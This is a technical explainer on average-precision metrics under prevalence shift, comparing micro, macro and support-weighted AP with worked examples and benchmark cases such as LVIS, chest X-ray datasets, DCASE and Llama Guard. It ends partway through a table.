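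Reweighting also cannot make up for a shortage of negatives. The demonstration in *Performance metrics in machine learning* has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and reaches 1% prevalence by repeating each negative 99 times. Positives that outscore all 100 negatives keep a precision of 1, although a larger sample would contain negatives that score higher still. The scores come from two known normal distributions, so the AP for unlimited data at 1% prevalence can be calculated. It is between 0.11 and 0.12, about a third of the reported 0.354. Estimating AP at a very low prevalence therefore requires many different negatives.

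### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, instead rescale both axes of the curve:

precision gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × FP/TP

recall gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × FN/TP

Each gain is 0 when the original precision or recall equals the prevalence, and 1 when it is perfect. Flagging every example gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 in any dataset, so this baseline no longer changes with prevalence.

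They mainly argue that the arithmetic mean of precisions in AUPRC has no useful meaning, because the F1 score combines precision and recall by a harmonic mean. The area under the gain curve, by contrast, is directly related to the expected F1 score on a similarly rescaled axis.

The area still depends on prevalence, as Siblini and colleagues point out. Precision gain simplifies to 1 − F/R, so prevalence doesn't affect it. For the detector with recall 0.8 and false positive rate 0.05, precision gain is 0.94 at any prevalence, but recall gain is 0.75 at 50% prevalence and 0.995 at 2%. At 1% prevalence, nine-tenths of the horizontal axis covers recalls between 1% and about 9%, so performance at higher recalls has little effect on the area.

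Small test sets can also leave most of the precision-recall-gain curve without data. With 20 positives at 1% prevalence, finding one positive already gives a recall of 5% and a recall gain of 0.81, so the curve has no data below a recall gain of 0.81. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for analysing model performance, reports that the full area is often undefined in such cases and provides a partial area.

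The choice of curve can also change which model looks best. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, and the gain area and AUPRC disagreed about the best model in 24% of them. On one dataset, AdaBoost had a lower AUPRC than logistic regression (0.724 against 0.773) but a higher gain area (0.714 against 0.687). The gain area leaves out the very top of the list, where recall is below the prevalence, and AdaBoost did badly there. That region may matter most to someone who can check only a few alerts. Prevalence-standardised AP is a better choice for rare positives because it keeps the top of the list and lets the user set the prevalence.

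### Matched test sets

Evaluators who build their own test sets can give each one the same share of positives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests detectors meant to notice faults, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine, while an agent plays a simulated moon-landing game. It pairs the detector's score at each moment after a fault begins with its score at the same moment of a run without the fault. This gives one negative for every positive, so chance AUPRC is about 0.5 for all nine types of fault.

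Matching by time also removes a misleading advantage from one detector, which seemed good at finding faults because its scores differ between early and late moments even when nothing is wrong. Its mean AUROC in the matched comparison was only 0.539. Faults are much rarer in most real systems than the 50% in this comparison, so these AUPRC values are useful for comparing detectors but would greatly overstate the precision of their alerts in use.

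### What reweighting assumes

Standardising two labelled test sets to the same prevalence removes the effect of their different shares of positives. Any remaining difference in AP comes from sampling noise or from changes in the score distributions of positives and negatives. Siblini and colleagues suggest using standardised AP to monitor a deployed model. If ordinary AP falls but standardised AP holds steady, a new threshold may be enough. If both fall, the model may need retraining.

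Predicting AP at a new site from an old test set requires the stronger assumption that positives and negatives each keep their score distributions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) states this assumption when it uses the formula from Siblini and colleagues.

The distribution of scores within each class often changes in out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A new scanner may raise the scores of healthy patients, and a specialist clinic may see more advanced disease than a screening programme. Jaspers and colleagues list seasons and sample selection among the common causes of prevalence shift, but selecting patients by severity also changes which positives are in the data.

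Labelled data from the new site make it possible to check this assumption. It is wrong if AUROC changes by more than sampling noise, or if recall or the false positive rate changes at a fixed threshold. An unchanged AUROC does not prove it right, because changes in different parts of the ranking can cancel out.

### Why other classes affect macro precision

With several classes, the prevalence of one affects the precision of another. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses a small example with classes x and y:

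| | Truly x | Truly y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted x | 15 | 5 |
| Predicted y | 10 | 10 |

Precision is 15/20 = 0.75 for x and 10/20 = 0.50 for y. If the number of y examples doubles and the classifier makes the same proportion of errors, it labels 10 of them x and 20 of them y. Precision for x falls to 15/25 = 0.60, although the classifier treats every x exactly as before, and precision for y rises to 20/30 = 0.67.

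The two changes nearly cancel here, and macro precision only moves from 0.625 to 0.633. Opitz shows that the change can approach 1 − 1/n for n classes in the worst case, or 0.67 for three. Macro recall stays at 0.63 because each class's recall depends only on its own examples. Macro averaging weights every class equally, but each class's precision still depends on the other classes.

The same applies to macro AP, since all the other classes supply the negatives for each class. If a condition that looks like pneumonia becomes more common, AP for pneumonia can fall even if pneumonia stays equally common. Adjusting only the share of positives would miss this, because the negatives have become harder. Opitz's remedy for macro precision is to reweight every true class to the same size, which also keeps the mix of negatives constant. He notes that his analysis does not cover domain shift, in which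 the examples of a class look different.

### Chest X-rays from four sources

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested each network on all four. They report macro AUPRC over five abnormality labels and a "no finding" label.

The share of images with a given label varies widely between collections. "No finding" applies to 23% of the images in CheXpert, from Stanford, and 75% in PadChest, from a Spanish hospital. The share with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, is 10.3% in CheXpert and 0.23% in PadChest. A pneumothorax detector with recall 0.8 and false positive rate 0.05 in both collections would have a precision of 0.65 in CheXpert and 0.04 in PadChest.

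The average prevalence over the six labels, however, is about 1/6 in every collection, because the label counts add up to roughly the number of images. Chance macro AUPRC is therefore always about 0.17, even when the prevalence of individual labels changes greatly.

Most networks did much worse on unfamiliar collections. These are the results for one of them, DenseNet161, after training on PadChest:

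| Test collection | Macro AUROC | Macro AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | 0.944 | 0.822 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.814 | 0.559 |
| CheXpert | 0.646 | 0.206 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.578 | 0.188 |

The change in prevalence cannot explain the whole drop, since AUROC also fell. The network's scores had clearly shifted, because with the same thresholds, average specificity (the share of negatives correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.715 on PadChest to 0.045 on CheXpert.

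Rafferty and Rajan observe that AUPRC fell more than AUROC. Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so this doesn't support their conclusion that the shift affected calibration and the retrieval of positives more than that order. AUPRC could have fallen further because the errors were concentrated near the top of the ranking, because some labels were rarer, or both. Rafferty and Rajan also say that macro averaging keeps the prevalences of particular datasets from dominating the comparison, but each label's AUPRC still depends on its own prevalence. Standardising each label's AP to a common prevalence would help separate the effect of prevalence from that of ranking errors.

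Rare labels can also make macro AUPRC unreliable. PadChest has only 48 images with pneumothorax, and a tenth of the patients go into the test set, so one of the six AUPRCs in the macro average is estimated from about five positive images.

### Which side is positive in OOD detection?

In OOD detection, whoever builds the benchmark chooses not only the mix of inputs but also whether the familiar or the unfamiliar ones count as the positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, report AUPRC both ways for this reason. In one test, they trained a classifier on film reviews and used its confidence to tell film reviews from product reviews:

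| Positive class | AUROC | AUPRC | Chance AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (film reviews) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Unfamiliar (product reviews) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the scores doesn't change AUROC, because every correctly ordered pair stays correct and every wrongly ordered pair stays wrong. AUPRC does change. The same detector on the same data scores 0.99 or 0.60, depending on which class is treated as positive. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to catch unfamiliar inputs.

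AUPRC comparisons within one paper can mislead too, if the share of positives differs between tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a classifier of everyday photographs, with familiar images as the positives. Its AUROC was 0.91 and its AUPRC 0.83 against pictures of scenes, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 against random noise. Noise looks easier to detect than scenes by AUPRC but harder by AUROC. However, familiar images made up 27% of the test with scenes and 43% of the test with noise, so the two AUPRC values are not directly comparable.

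Later papers differ on which class counts as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) counts unfamiliar inputs as positive and includes one for every five familiar inputs, so a random detector would have an AUPRC of about 0.17. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) counts familiar inputs as positive. Both papers also report the false positive rate at a fixed recall, which does not depend on prevalence but does depend on which class is positive. In the 2018 paper, it is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags as unfamiliar, and in the 2026 paper, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar.

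## Why can micro and macro AP rank methods in opposite order?

Micro and macro AP weight classes differently, and only micro AP compares scores across classes. Either difference can reverse the ranking of two methods. Micro AP favors methods that do well on common classes or score all classes on the same scale, while macro AP favors methods that do well on rare classes.

### Both metrics as averages over positives

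When there are several classes, every positive has two precisions. Its class precision is the share of positives in its own class's list, down to its rank. Its pooled precision is the same share in the list that combines all classes. If there are K classes, with m positives in the class concerned and M positives in total, all three averages are weighted sums over the M positives:

| Average | Weight of each positive | Precision used |
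|---|---|---|
| Macro AP | 1/(K × m) | class |
| Support-weighted AP | 1/M | class |
| Micro AP | 1/M | pooled |

Support-weighted AP uses the same precisions as macro AP and the same weights as micro AP. The step from macro to support-weighted AP therefore shows the effect of the weights, and the step from there to micro AP shows the effect of pooling. (Its value doesn't have to lie between the other two.)

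Rescaling one class's scores in a way that preserves their order, such as halving them, doesn't change any class precision but can change the pooled precisions of every class.

The term "micro" can be misleading. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) use "micro-AUC" for a support-weighted mean of the classes' ROC areas, and warn that this is not the area obtained by pooling the scores. In *Efficient AUC Optimization for Information Ranking Applications*, Welleck (2015) also weights each class's ROC area by the class's share of the data. Neither average depends on whether scores are comparable across classes, so it is worth checking what a paper means by "micro".

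### Three models on six items

Suppose three models, V, W and Z, score the same six items for two labels. Label A has four positives and two negatives, and label B has one positive and five negatives. These are the pooled rankings, from the highest score to the lowest, with A+ for a positive of label A and B− for a negative of label B:

| Model | Pooled ranking |
|---|---|
| V | A+ A+ A+ A+ B− B− B− B− B− B+ A− A− |
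| W | A+ A+ A− A+ A+ B− B+, then one A− and four B− |
| Z | B+ B− B− B− B− B− A+ A+ A+ A+ A− A− |

V ranks A perfectly but puts B's only positive last of six, so its AP is 1 on A and 1/6 on B. In the pooled list, the positives are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Precision is 1 at the first four and 5/10 at the last, which gives a micro AP of 4.5/5 = 0.900.

W makes one mistake in each label. A's positives are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5 of A's list, with precisions 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. B's positive is at rank 2 of B's list, with precision 1/2. In the pooled list, A's positives keep the same precisions, and B's positive is at rank 7, with precision 5/7.

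Z ranks both labels perfectly, but its scores for B are all higher than its scores for A. In the pooled list, precision is 1 at B's positive and 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10 at A's four positives.

| Model | AP for A | AP for B | Macro AP | Support-weighted AP | Micro AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| W | 0.888 | 0.500 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.853 |
| Z | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.521 |

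Macro AP ranks the models Z, W, V, and micro AP ranks them V, W, Z. Changing the weights is enough to move V above W, but Z stays first until the lists are pooled, when it drops to last.

The explanation is the same if we change the precisions before the weights. Averaging the pooled precisions within each label, then weighting the labels equally, gives 0.750 for V, 0.801 for W and 0.701 for Z. Pooling alone therefore puts Z last but leaves V behind W.

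### The effect of the weights

V's AP is 0.11 higher than W's on label A and 0.33 lower on label B. Macro AP weights the two labels equally, so W wins. Support-weighted AP gives A four times the weight of B, so V wins narrowly. If the APs for each label stayed the same, V would win on this weighted average whenever A had more than about three times as many positives as B.

For any number of classes, the difference between the two averages is

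support-weighted AP − macro AP = Cov(m, AP) / mean(m)

where Cov is the covariance, across classes, between the number of positives and the AP. The difference is positive if classes with more positives tend to have higher APs, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Prati and Johari prove the corresponding result for ROC area: the two averages are equal exactly when the covariance is zero.

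The weights can differ greatly when there are many rare classes. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (Rubin, Chambers and colleagues, 2011) used 30,658 New York Times articles with 4,185 subject labels. Each label applied to 40 articles on average, but the median was only three. The rarer half of the labels would therefore get half the weight in a macro average over all labels, but they account for less than 4% of the positives. A model could fail on all of them and lose very little support-weighted AP.

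Recall at a fixed operating point shows the effect of the weights alone. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier labels 100 observations from classes of 50, 30 and 20, and finds only half of the smallest class. Macro recall is 74.4% and micro recall is 80.0%. Micro recall is the number of positives found divided by the total number of positives. This equals support-weighted recall, so pooling does not contribute to the difference. Baygin and colleagues consider a support-weighted average acceptable if the report also gives the weights.

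### The effect of pooling

At any threshold, pooled precision is the average of the classes' precisions, weighted by the number of alerts in each class. For example, a threshold at the score of Z's highest-scoring A positive flags one item for A, correctly, and all six items for B, only one of them correctly. Pooled precision is then (1 × 1 + 6 × 1/6)/7 = 2/7. No negatives rank above that positive in A's list, but the five false alerts for B lower its pooled precision.

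Pooling can also raise precision. In V, the precision for class B at its positive is 1/6, but the same threshold flags four correct items for A, so the pooled precision is 5/10. This is why V and W both have a higher micro AP than support-weighted AP.

*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026), a paper on finding edited copies of images, states that macro AP is mathematically an upper bound on micro AP. V and W show that this is wrong. It is also wrong when every class has the same number of positives. For example, suppose two search queries each have one match and one non-match. In the first query, the match scores 0.9 and the non-match 0.1. In the second, the match scores 0.2 and the non-match 0.3. Macro AP is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. In the pooled list, the matches are at ranks 1 and 3, so micro AP is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

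But the paper is right about the case it illustrates. In that case, each query's match ranks first, so macro AP is 100% even though no single threshold separates all matches from all non-matches.

Copy detection is useful for studying the effect of pooling in real data. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) describes a benchmark in which a system compares altered images with a million reference images to find their sources. Each query image is treated as a class. No query has more than one correct match, so macro and support-weighted AP both give equal weight to every query with a match. Any difference between macro and micro AP must therefore come from pooling.

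*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* reports a reversal on this benchmark. It compares two versions of a baseline model, one of which trained on difficult non-matches drawn from the whole training set:

| Version | Macro AP | Micro AP | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficult non-matches | 76.4% | 68.9% | 60.6% |
| Without them | 77.1% | 57.7% | 30.0% |

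The version without this training is slightly better at ranking candidates for a single query. But it finds only half as many copies as the other version when the system uses one threshold for all queries and 90% of alerts have to be correct. A user who needs such a threshold would therefore choose the worse version if they relied on macro AP.

The benchmark also has many queries with no correct match, including 40,000 of the 50,000 in its development set. AP is undefined for these queries, so macro AP leaves out their false matches, however high they score, while micro AP includes them. The same is true of any class with no positives in the test set, which is common for rare classes in small samples.

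### What the pooling gap reveals

Prati and Johari used simulations to test how much it can matter when scores are not comparable across classes, measuring ROC area instead of AP. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 200 examples with five independent classes. When they distorted each class's scores with a different increasing function, the support-weighted mean area exceeded the pooled area by 0.072 on average. When all classes shared a scale, the median difference was 0.002. They note that these figures apply only to their simulated data, and that different score scales don't always produce a gap.

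Support-weighted AP is therefore worth reporting alongside micro and macro AP. If a method has a high support-weighted AP and a much lower micro AP, as Z does, it ranks examples well within classes, but its scores probably aren't comparable across classes.

A small gap doesn't prove that scores are comparable, though, because pooling can also improve the result when a model gives higher scores to more common classes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images have label A, 10 have label B, and a model gives every image a score of 0.20 for A and 0.01 for B. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't separate positives from negatives within either label, so the ROC area for each label is 0.5. The pooled ROC area is 0.75, because most positives belong to A and all of A's scores are higher than B's.

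The same model, which gives each class a constant score equal to its prevalence, has a macro AP of 0.105, a support-weighted AP of 0.191 and a micro AP of 0.195. Positives make up 10.5% of the pooled list, so the micro AP looks almost twice as good as chance. When classes differ in prevalence, this kind of model is therefore a better baseline for micro AP than the pooled positive rate.

A more direct check groups the examples in each class by score and compares the share of positives in each group. If there are too few positives for this, the gap between support-weighted and micro AP is still a useful warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause.

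### Why shifted data can widen the gap

New data can change a model's scores by different amounts in different classes, which can lower micro AP without changing macro AP.

Suppose a model gives these scores on familiar data:

- Label A: positives 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75; negatives 0.20 and 0.10.
- Label B: positive 0.95; negatives 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.31.

All five positives outscore all the negatives, so macro, support-weighted and micro AP are 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier finds every positive without a false alert. Then a new scanner cuts every score for label A to a third. A's positives now score between 0.25 and 0.30, below all of B's negatives, and the pooled ranking is the same as Z's. Macro AP is still 1, but micro AP falls to 0.521, and at the same threshold the classifier finds only one of the five positives.

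If the scores for B had also fallen to a third, micro AP would have stayed at 1, even though no scores would have reached the old threshold. Micro AP can change when the scores of different classes shift by different factors, but not when they all shift by the same factor. A team that keeps its old threshold on new data also needs to check precision and recall at that threshold.

Average specificity fell sharply in Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray study, which shows that scores can change a lot between hospitals. But an average doesn't show whether the scores for different findings moved by different amounts, so the result suggests that a wider gap is possible but doesn't demonstrate one. Shifts in real data also usually change some rankings within classes, which affects macro AP too.

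Scores can stop being comparable even if their distributions among positives and negatives don't change. Prati and Johari prove that if at least one score occurs among both positives and negatives, scores that are perfectly calibrated at one prevalence are miscalibrated at every other. Suppose a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of being positive for both A and B. The prevalence of A then falls from 10% to 1%, while B's stays the same. The odds that an example with this score is positive for A fall by a factor of 11, from 3:7 to 3:77. A score of 0.3 now means a chance of about 4% for A and still 30% for B, but a shared queue would give the two equal priority.

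Macro AP also changes in this case, because A's AP depends on its prevalence. Standardising each class's AP to a fixed prevalence removes that effect, but it can't show that the shared queue is now in the wrong order.

Changing the class mix also changes the weights in micro and support-weighted AP. If A became less common, W could overtake V on support-weighted AP even if both models ranked examples as before. Macro AP always weights A and B equally, although their individual APs may change.

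### One threshold or several?

The choice of average involves two separate questions: whether all classes share a threshold, and whether each class or each positive should count equally. Macro and micro AP each answer both questions at once, and they cover only two of the four combinations:

| | Separate threshold for each class | One shared threshold or queue |
|---|---|---|
| Every class counts equally | Macro AP | Pooled precision, averaged within each class and then across classes |
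| Every positive counts equally | Support-weighted AP | Micro AP |

Micro AP suits a team of moderators who work through one list of alerts about fraud, threats and other harms, if missed cases are all about equally serious. If rare harms matter as much as common ones, the top right combination is closer to what the team needs, but it is not a standard metric. Reporting each class's recall at the shared threshold would be easier to understand.

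In a search engine, by contrast, users see only the results for their own query, so it doesn't matter whether another query's results have higher scores. *Not All Pairs are Equal* (2024), a paper on video retrieval, therefore uses macro AP over queries as its main retrieval metric. For detection, it describes micro AP as measuring how well a single threshold works across queries.

A hospital that sets a separate threshold for each finding doesn't need comparable scores either. Macro AP is appropriate if all findings matter equally, and support-weighted AP is appropriate if all positive cases matter equally. But when the same staff review all the alerts, separate thresholds can still produce too many alerts in total.

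An experiment by Rubin and colleagues shows how this can happen. They used several models to assign subject labels to European legal documents, and averaged the F1 score over documents. For one model, setting the number of predicted labels to each document's true number gave a macro F1 of 0.420 and a micro F1 of 0.421. Choosing the best cut-off for each document raised macro F1 to 0.526 but reduced micro F1 to 0.324. If a document's true labels are far down its list, even its best cut-off lets in many false ones, and these all count in the micro score. With the strongest model, both scores rose. (Both kinds of cut-off rely on the true labels, so a real system could not use them.)

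### What calibration can and cannot repair

Calibrating each class separately converts its scores into estimated probabilities, usually with an increasing function fitted to labelled examples. If the function is strictly increasing, macro and support-weighted AP stay the same and only micro AP can change. (Some methods give nearby scores the same value, and these ties can change AP within a class as well.)

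In the three-model example, rescaling can raise Z's micro AP from 0.521 to 1, since both of its labels already have perfect rankings. No order-preserving rescaling can raise V above 0.900 or W above 0.853, because their remaining errors are within labels. After rescaling, Z would rank first on every average. If the scores can be recalibrated before use, it makes sense to recalibrate every model before comparing micro APs. Skipping this step may lead to rejecting the model with the best rankings because of a problem that is easy to fix.

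Rare classes are the hardest to calibrate because they have so few positives. Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* that the best methods of calibrating each class on training data raised an object detector's micro AP from 27.8% to 29.5%, but lowered it for rare classes from 16.1% to about 13%. Calibrating on the evaluation data, which is possible only as an experiment, raised the rare-class figure to between 22% and 25%. The scores for rare classes could therefore be made much more comparable, but the training data wasn't sufficient to do it.

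Known negatives are usually much easier to find, and they can help align scores without any labelled positives. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* compares each query with a separate set of training images known not to match it, then subtracts twice the similarity of the tenth-closest of these images from all of the query's scores. This raised one method's micro AP from 16.5% to 36.4% and another's from 17.3% to 37.2%. The order within each query stayed the same, so macro AP on the full lists could not have changed. This correction makes high scores more comparable across queries, but it doesn't turn them into probabilities.

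Scores calibrated on old data may also be miscalibrated on new data. If only prevalence has changed and the new prevalence of each class is known, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones restores calibration. In the earlier example, this would turn A's score of 0.3 into about 0.04. If positives or negatives also look different in the new data, this correction is unreliable, and recalibration needs labelled examples from the new setting, including positives from the rare classes.

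## Do micro and macro AP disagree on real benchmarks?

Micro and macro AP usually agree on which of two methods is better, but they disagree often enough to change winners. In two rounds of a sound-tagging challenge that published both, the two averages ranked between 7% and 20% of system pairs in opposite orders. A study of object detectors contains fewer clear reversals, but one improvement raised micro AP by almost three times as much as macro AP. Papers on content moderation seldom publish both averages, so the extent of disagreement there is largely unknown.

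### Three versions of AP on LVIS

Dave and colleagues studied LVIS, a benchmark of photographs containing objects from 1,203 categories. A detector draws boxes on each photograph and gives every box a category and a score. A box is a true positive if it closely overlaps an object of that category. An object that no box matches adds zero to the average precision.

The categories differ enormously in size, so the two averages weight them very differently:

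| Group | Categories | Objects per category | Share of weight in macro AP | Share of weight in micro AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 337 | 3.6 | 28% | 0.5% |
| Common | 461 | 28.4 | 38% | 5% |
| Frequent | 405 | 569.0 | 34% | 94% |

Dave and colleagues compare three measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

- The original AP averages the categories' APs, but counts only the 300 highest-scoring boxes in each image, whatever their category.
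- Fixed AP is a true macro AP. It keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring boxes of each category across the whole test set and has no limit per image.
- Pooled AP is a micro AP. It uses the same boxes as Fixed AP but ranks all categories in one list.

The limit of 300 boxes per image keeps the original evaluation fast, but a box reported for one category can leave no room for a box from another. There are 1,203 categories, so a detector can't report even one box for each.

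### How a worse ranking got a better score

An example from Dave and colleagues shows why this competition is a problem. Suppose the limit is two boxes per image and the detector's scores are perfectly calibrated. It finds two objects of class A, each scored 1.0, and one of class B, scored 0.8. Keeping the two highest-scoring boxes gives an AP of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the mean is 0.5. Replacing one A box with the B box lowers the AP for A to 0.5 but raises the expected AP for B to 0.8. The mean rises to 0.65, even though the removed box was certainly right and the new one may be wrong.

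Dave and colleagues used the same trick on LVIS. They kept only an ordinary detector's top 10,000 boxes for each category before applying the limit of 300 boxes per image, which removed many boxes for frequent categories and made room for rare ones. The original AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8 overall and from 12.6 to 15.5 on rare categories, and it fell by only 0.1 on frequent ones. The overall gain of 1.2 points, with no change to the detector, was about as large as a typical new method achieved at the time.

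Fixed AP also keeps 10,000 boxes per category, but the trick can't improve it because the categories no longer share a limit. The problem mainly affects benchmarks with many categories. Raising the limit from 300 to 10,000 boxes per image increased the original AP on LVIS from 22.6 to 26.1. On COCO, a similar benchmark with 80 categories, raising it from 100 to 10,000 added only 0.1.

### How each measure ranked the detectors

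Dave and colleagues then changed one part of a detector at a time and measured the results. Their baseline already oversamples images with rare categories during training.

| Detector | Original AP | Macro AP | Micro AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.3 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Federated loss | 24.7 | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| EQL loss | 24.0 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| BaGS loss | 24.5 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Objectness score | 23.2 | 25.3 | 26.2 |
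| Normalised classifier | 23.2 | 26.3 | 25.7 |
| Uniform sampling | 18.4 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| Class-aware sampling | 19.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Larger network (ResNeXt-101) | 26.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 |

The three losses are training objectives that reduce the penalty for predicting rare categories. The Federated loss scores highest of the three on both averages, but it gains only 0.8 points over the baseline on macro AP and 2.2 on micro AP. Dave and colleagues conclude that it improves the ranking of boxes across categories. Part of the gain could come from better detection of frequent objects, whose mean AP rose by 1.1 points. The published tables do not include support-weighted AP, which would help separate the two effects.

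Sampling shows the effect of the weights more clearly. Replacing uniform random sampling of training images with the baseline's extra sampling of rare categories raises macro AP from 22.8 to 25.5, while micro AP barely changes, from 25.7 to 25.6. Rare categories contribute just 0.5% of the objects, so a team that looked only at micro AP would see no reason to sample them more often.

The clearest reversal is between two changes to the detector's classifier. One multiplies every category's score by an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object. The other normalises the classifier's inputs and weights to a standard length. The normalised classifier led by 1.0 point on macro AP, but the objectness score led by 0.5 points on micro AP. On a stronger detector, the normalised classifier led by 1.8 points on macro AP and the two tied on micro AP.

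The original AP sometimes ranked methods differently from both macro and micro AP. Class-aware sampling, which first picks a category and then an image that contains it, beat uniform sampling by 0.8 points on the original AP but lost by 1.3 on macro AP and 4.0 on micro AP. The choice of average hardly matters when a change makes a detector better at nearly everything, as with the larger network, which improved all three measures by at least 3 points.

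The calibration experiment from the previous section used the detector with the Federated loss. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to each category's scores, raised overall micro AP by 1.7 points but lowered micro AP on rare categories by 3.0. That drop doesn't show up in macro AP either, so it is visible only when micro AP is computed separately for rare categories.

### What LVIS papers report now

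Fixed AP is now common in papers that use LVIS, although it has not fully replaced the original AP. *DETR-ViP* (2026) reports Fixed AP overall and for each frequency group. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports both measures, and its larger model scores 38.1 on the original AP and 40.2 on Fixed AP.

*YOLOE* (2025) and *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) report Fixed AP for drawing boxes but standard AP for segmentation (tracing the outline of each object). Pooled AP does not seem to have been adopted as widely as Fixed AP, so recent LVIS results provide little evidence about whether scores are comparable across categories.

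The choice between the original and Fixed AP can still affect whether a new method looks better. *OV-DEIM* (2026) reports that its small, medium and large models beat the corresponding YOLOE models by 2.0, 0.7 and 0.4 points on the original AP, but score only comparably on Fixed AP. Dave and colleagues found that older detectors' gains on the original AP also often shrank or disappeared on Fixed AP. The improvement may therefore come from which boxes survive the limit rather than from better ranking within each category.

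The limit also still causes problems for researchers who use the official AP. In *The Cost of Omission* (2026), a detector that searched 4,809 images for all 1,203 categories reported only 28,236 boxes for eight chosen categories. It reported 290,111 boxes when it searched for those eight alone, so the paper calls the full search a weak reference.

Software defaults may help keep the original measure in use. Detectron2, a widely used object detection toolkit, has a documented LVIS default of 300 boxes per image. According to its COCO evaluation page, Fixed and Pooled AP need a higher limit than the usual 100.

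Other evaluations don't rank predictions. *GroundAnything* (2026) compares vision-language models on LVIS by precision, recall and F1. When a box needs at least 50% overlap to count as correct, GroundingDINO has a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 52.6%, while Qwen3-VL-4B has 76.2% and 59.6%. These figures cover only one operating point per model, so they don't show which model would have higher precision at equal recall.

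### Two averages for urban sounds

DCASE (2019) and DCASE (2020), two rounds of a sound recognition challenge, reported both micro and macro AUPRC. Systems had to identify which of 23 noise sources, such as types of engine, were audible in 10-second recordings from New York City. The sources were divided into eight broader groups. All the recordings came from the same sensor network, but volunteers labelled the training set and the organisers labelled the test set, so the labelling standards may differ somewhat.

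Comparing every pair of systems in the published tables gives the following results:

| Round and label level | Systems | Pairs in opposite order | Highest micro AUPRC | Highest macro AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, broad groups | 23 | 47 of 253 (19%) | MNv2_1 | MNv2_2 |
| 2019, individual sources | 19 | 24 of 171 (14%) | MNv2_1 | MNv2_1 |
| 2020, broad groups | 23 | 50 of 253 (20%) | PANN_Ens | PANN_Ens and UrbanNet_3 (tie) |
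| 2020, individual sources | 23 | 17 of 253 (7%) | PANN_Ens | UrbanNet_3 |

(The second row leaves out four systems with a score of zero. Even for individual sources, the macro figure is the mean of eight areas, one for each broad group.)

Many of these reversals are small, and the tables give no margins of error. For individual sources in 2020, PANN_Ens leads UrbanNet_3 by 0.768 to 0.755 on micro AUPRC but trails by 0.573 to 0.581 on macro. UrbanNet_3's macro lead comes from the music group, where it scores 0.637 against 0.501. Without that group, PANN_Ens would lead on both averages. Several systems also come from the same team and differ only slightly, so the pairs are not independent evidence.

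One reversal between macro and micro AUPRC is too large to dismiss. On the broad groups in 2020, a system called Bai_2 beats the organisers' baseline on macro AUPRC, 0.547 to 0.510, and is better in five of the eight groups, but it loses on micro AUPRC, 0.542 to 0.749.

The baseline leads Bai_2 by 0.207 on micro AUPRC, which is more than unequal weights alone can explain. Its biggest lead in any group is 0.168, for powered saws, so no weighted average of the eight areas could put it further ahead than that. Pooling must account for the rest, which suggests that Bai_2's scores are less comparable across groups than the baseline's.

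The choice of average also affected which systems appeared in the team rankings. DCASE's 2019 table lists each team's system with the highest micro AUPRC, while the 2020 table lists the one with the highest macro AUPRC. Seven teams entered more than one system in the 2019 ranking for broad groups. For five of them, selecting by macro AUPRC would have changed which system was listed.

### What moderation papers report

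Guard models check the messages people send to a chatbot and its replies for several kinds of harm. Papers could report micro or macro AP across these kinds, but they often report a single area under the precision-recall curve for classifying text as safe or unsafe.

This binary area differs from micro AP because it ranks each text only once, by one score, and the model gets credit for flagging a harmful text even if it assigns the wrong category of harm. Micro AP ranks each text once per category, and a high score for the wrong category counts as a false positive.

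Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used the binary area for the main results in *Llama Guard*. They compared Meta's Llama Guard model with OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Both APIs score each category separately, so the comparison used each text's highest category score. If one category's scores are consistently too high, harmless texts can rise to the top of the ranking. The binary area therefore also depends on whether scores are comparable across categories.

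The paper gives separate areas for six kinds of harm too. These are some of the results for user prompts from its own test set, with the mean of the six added:

| | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
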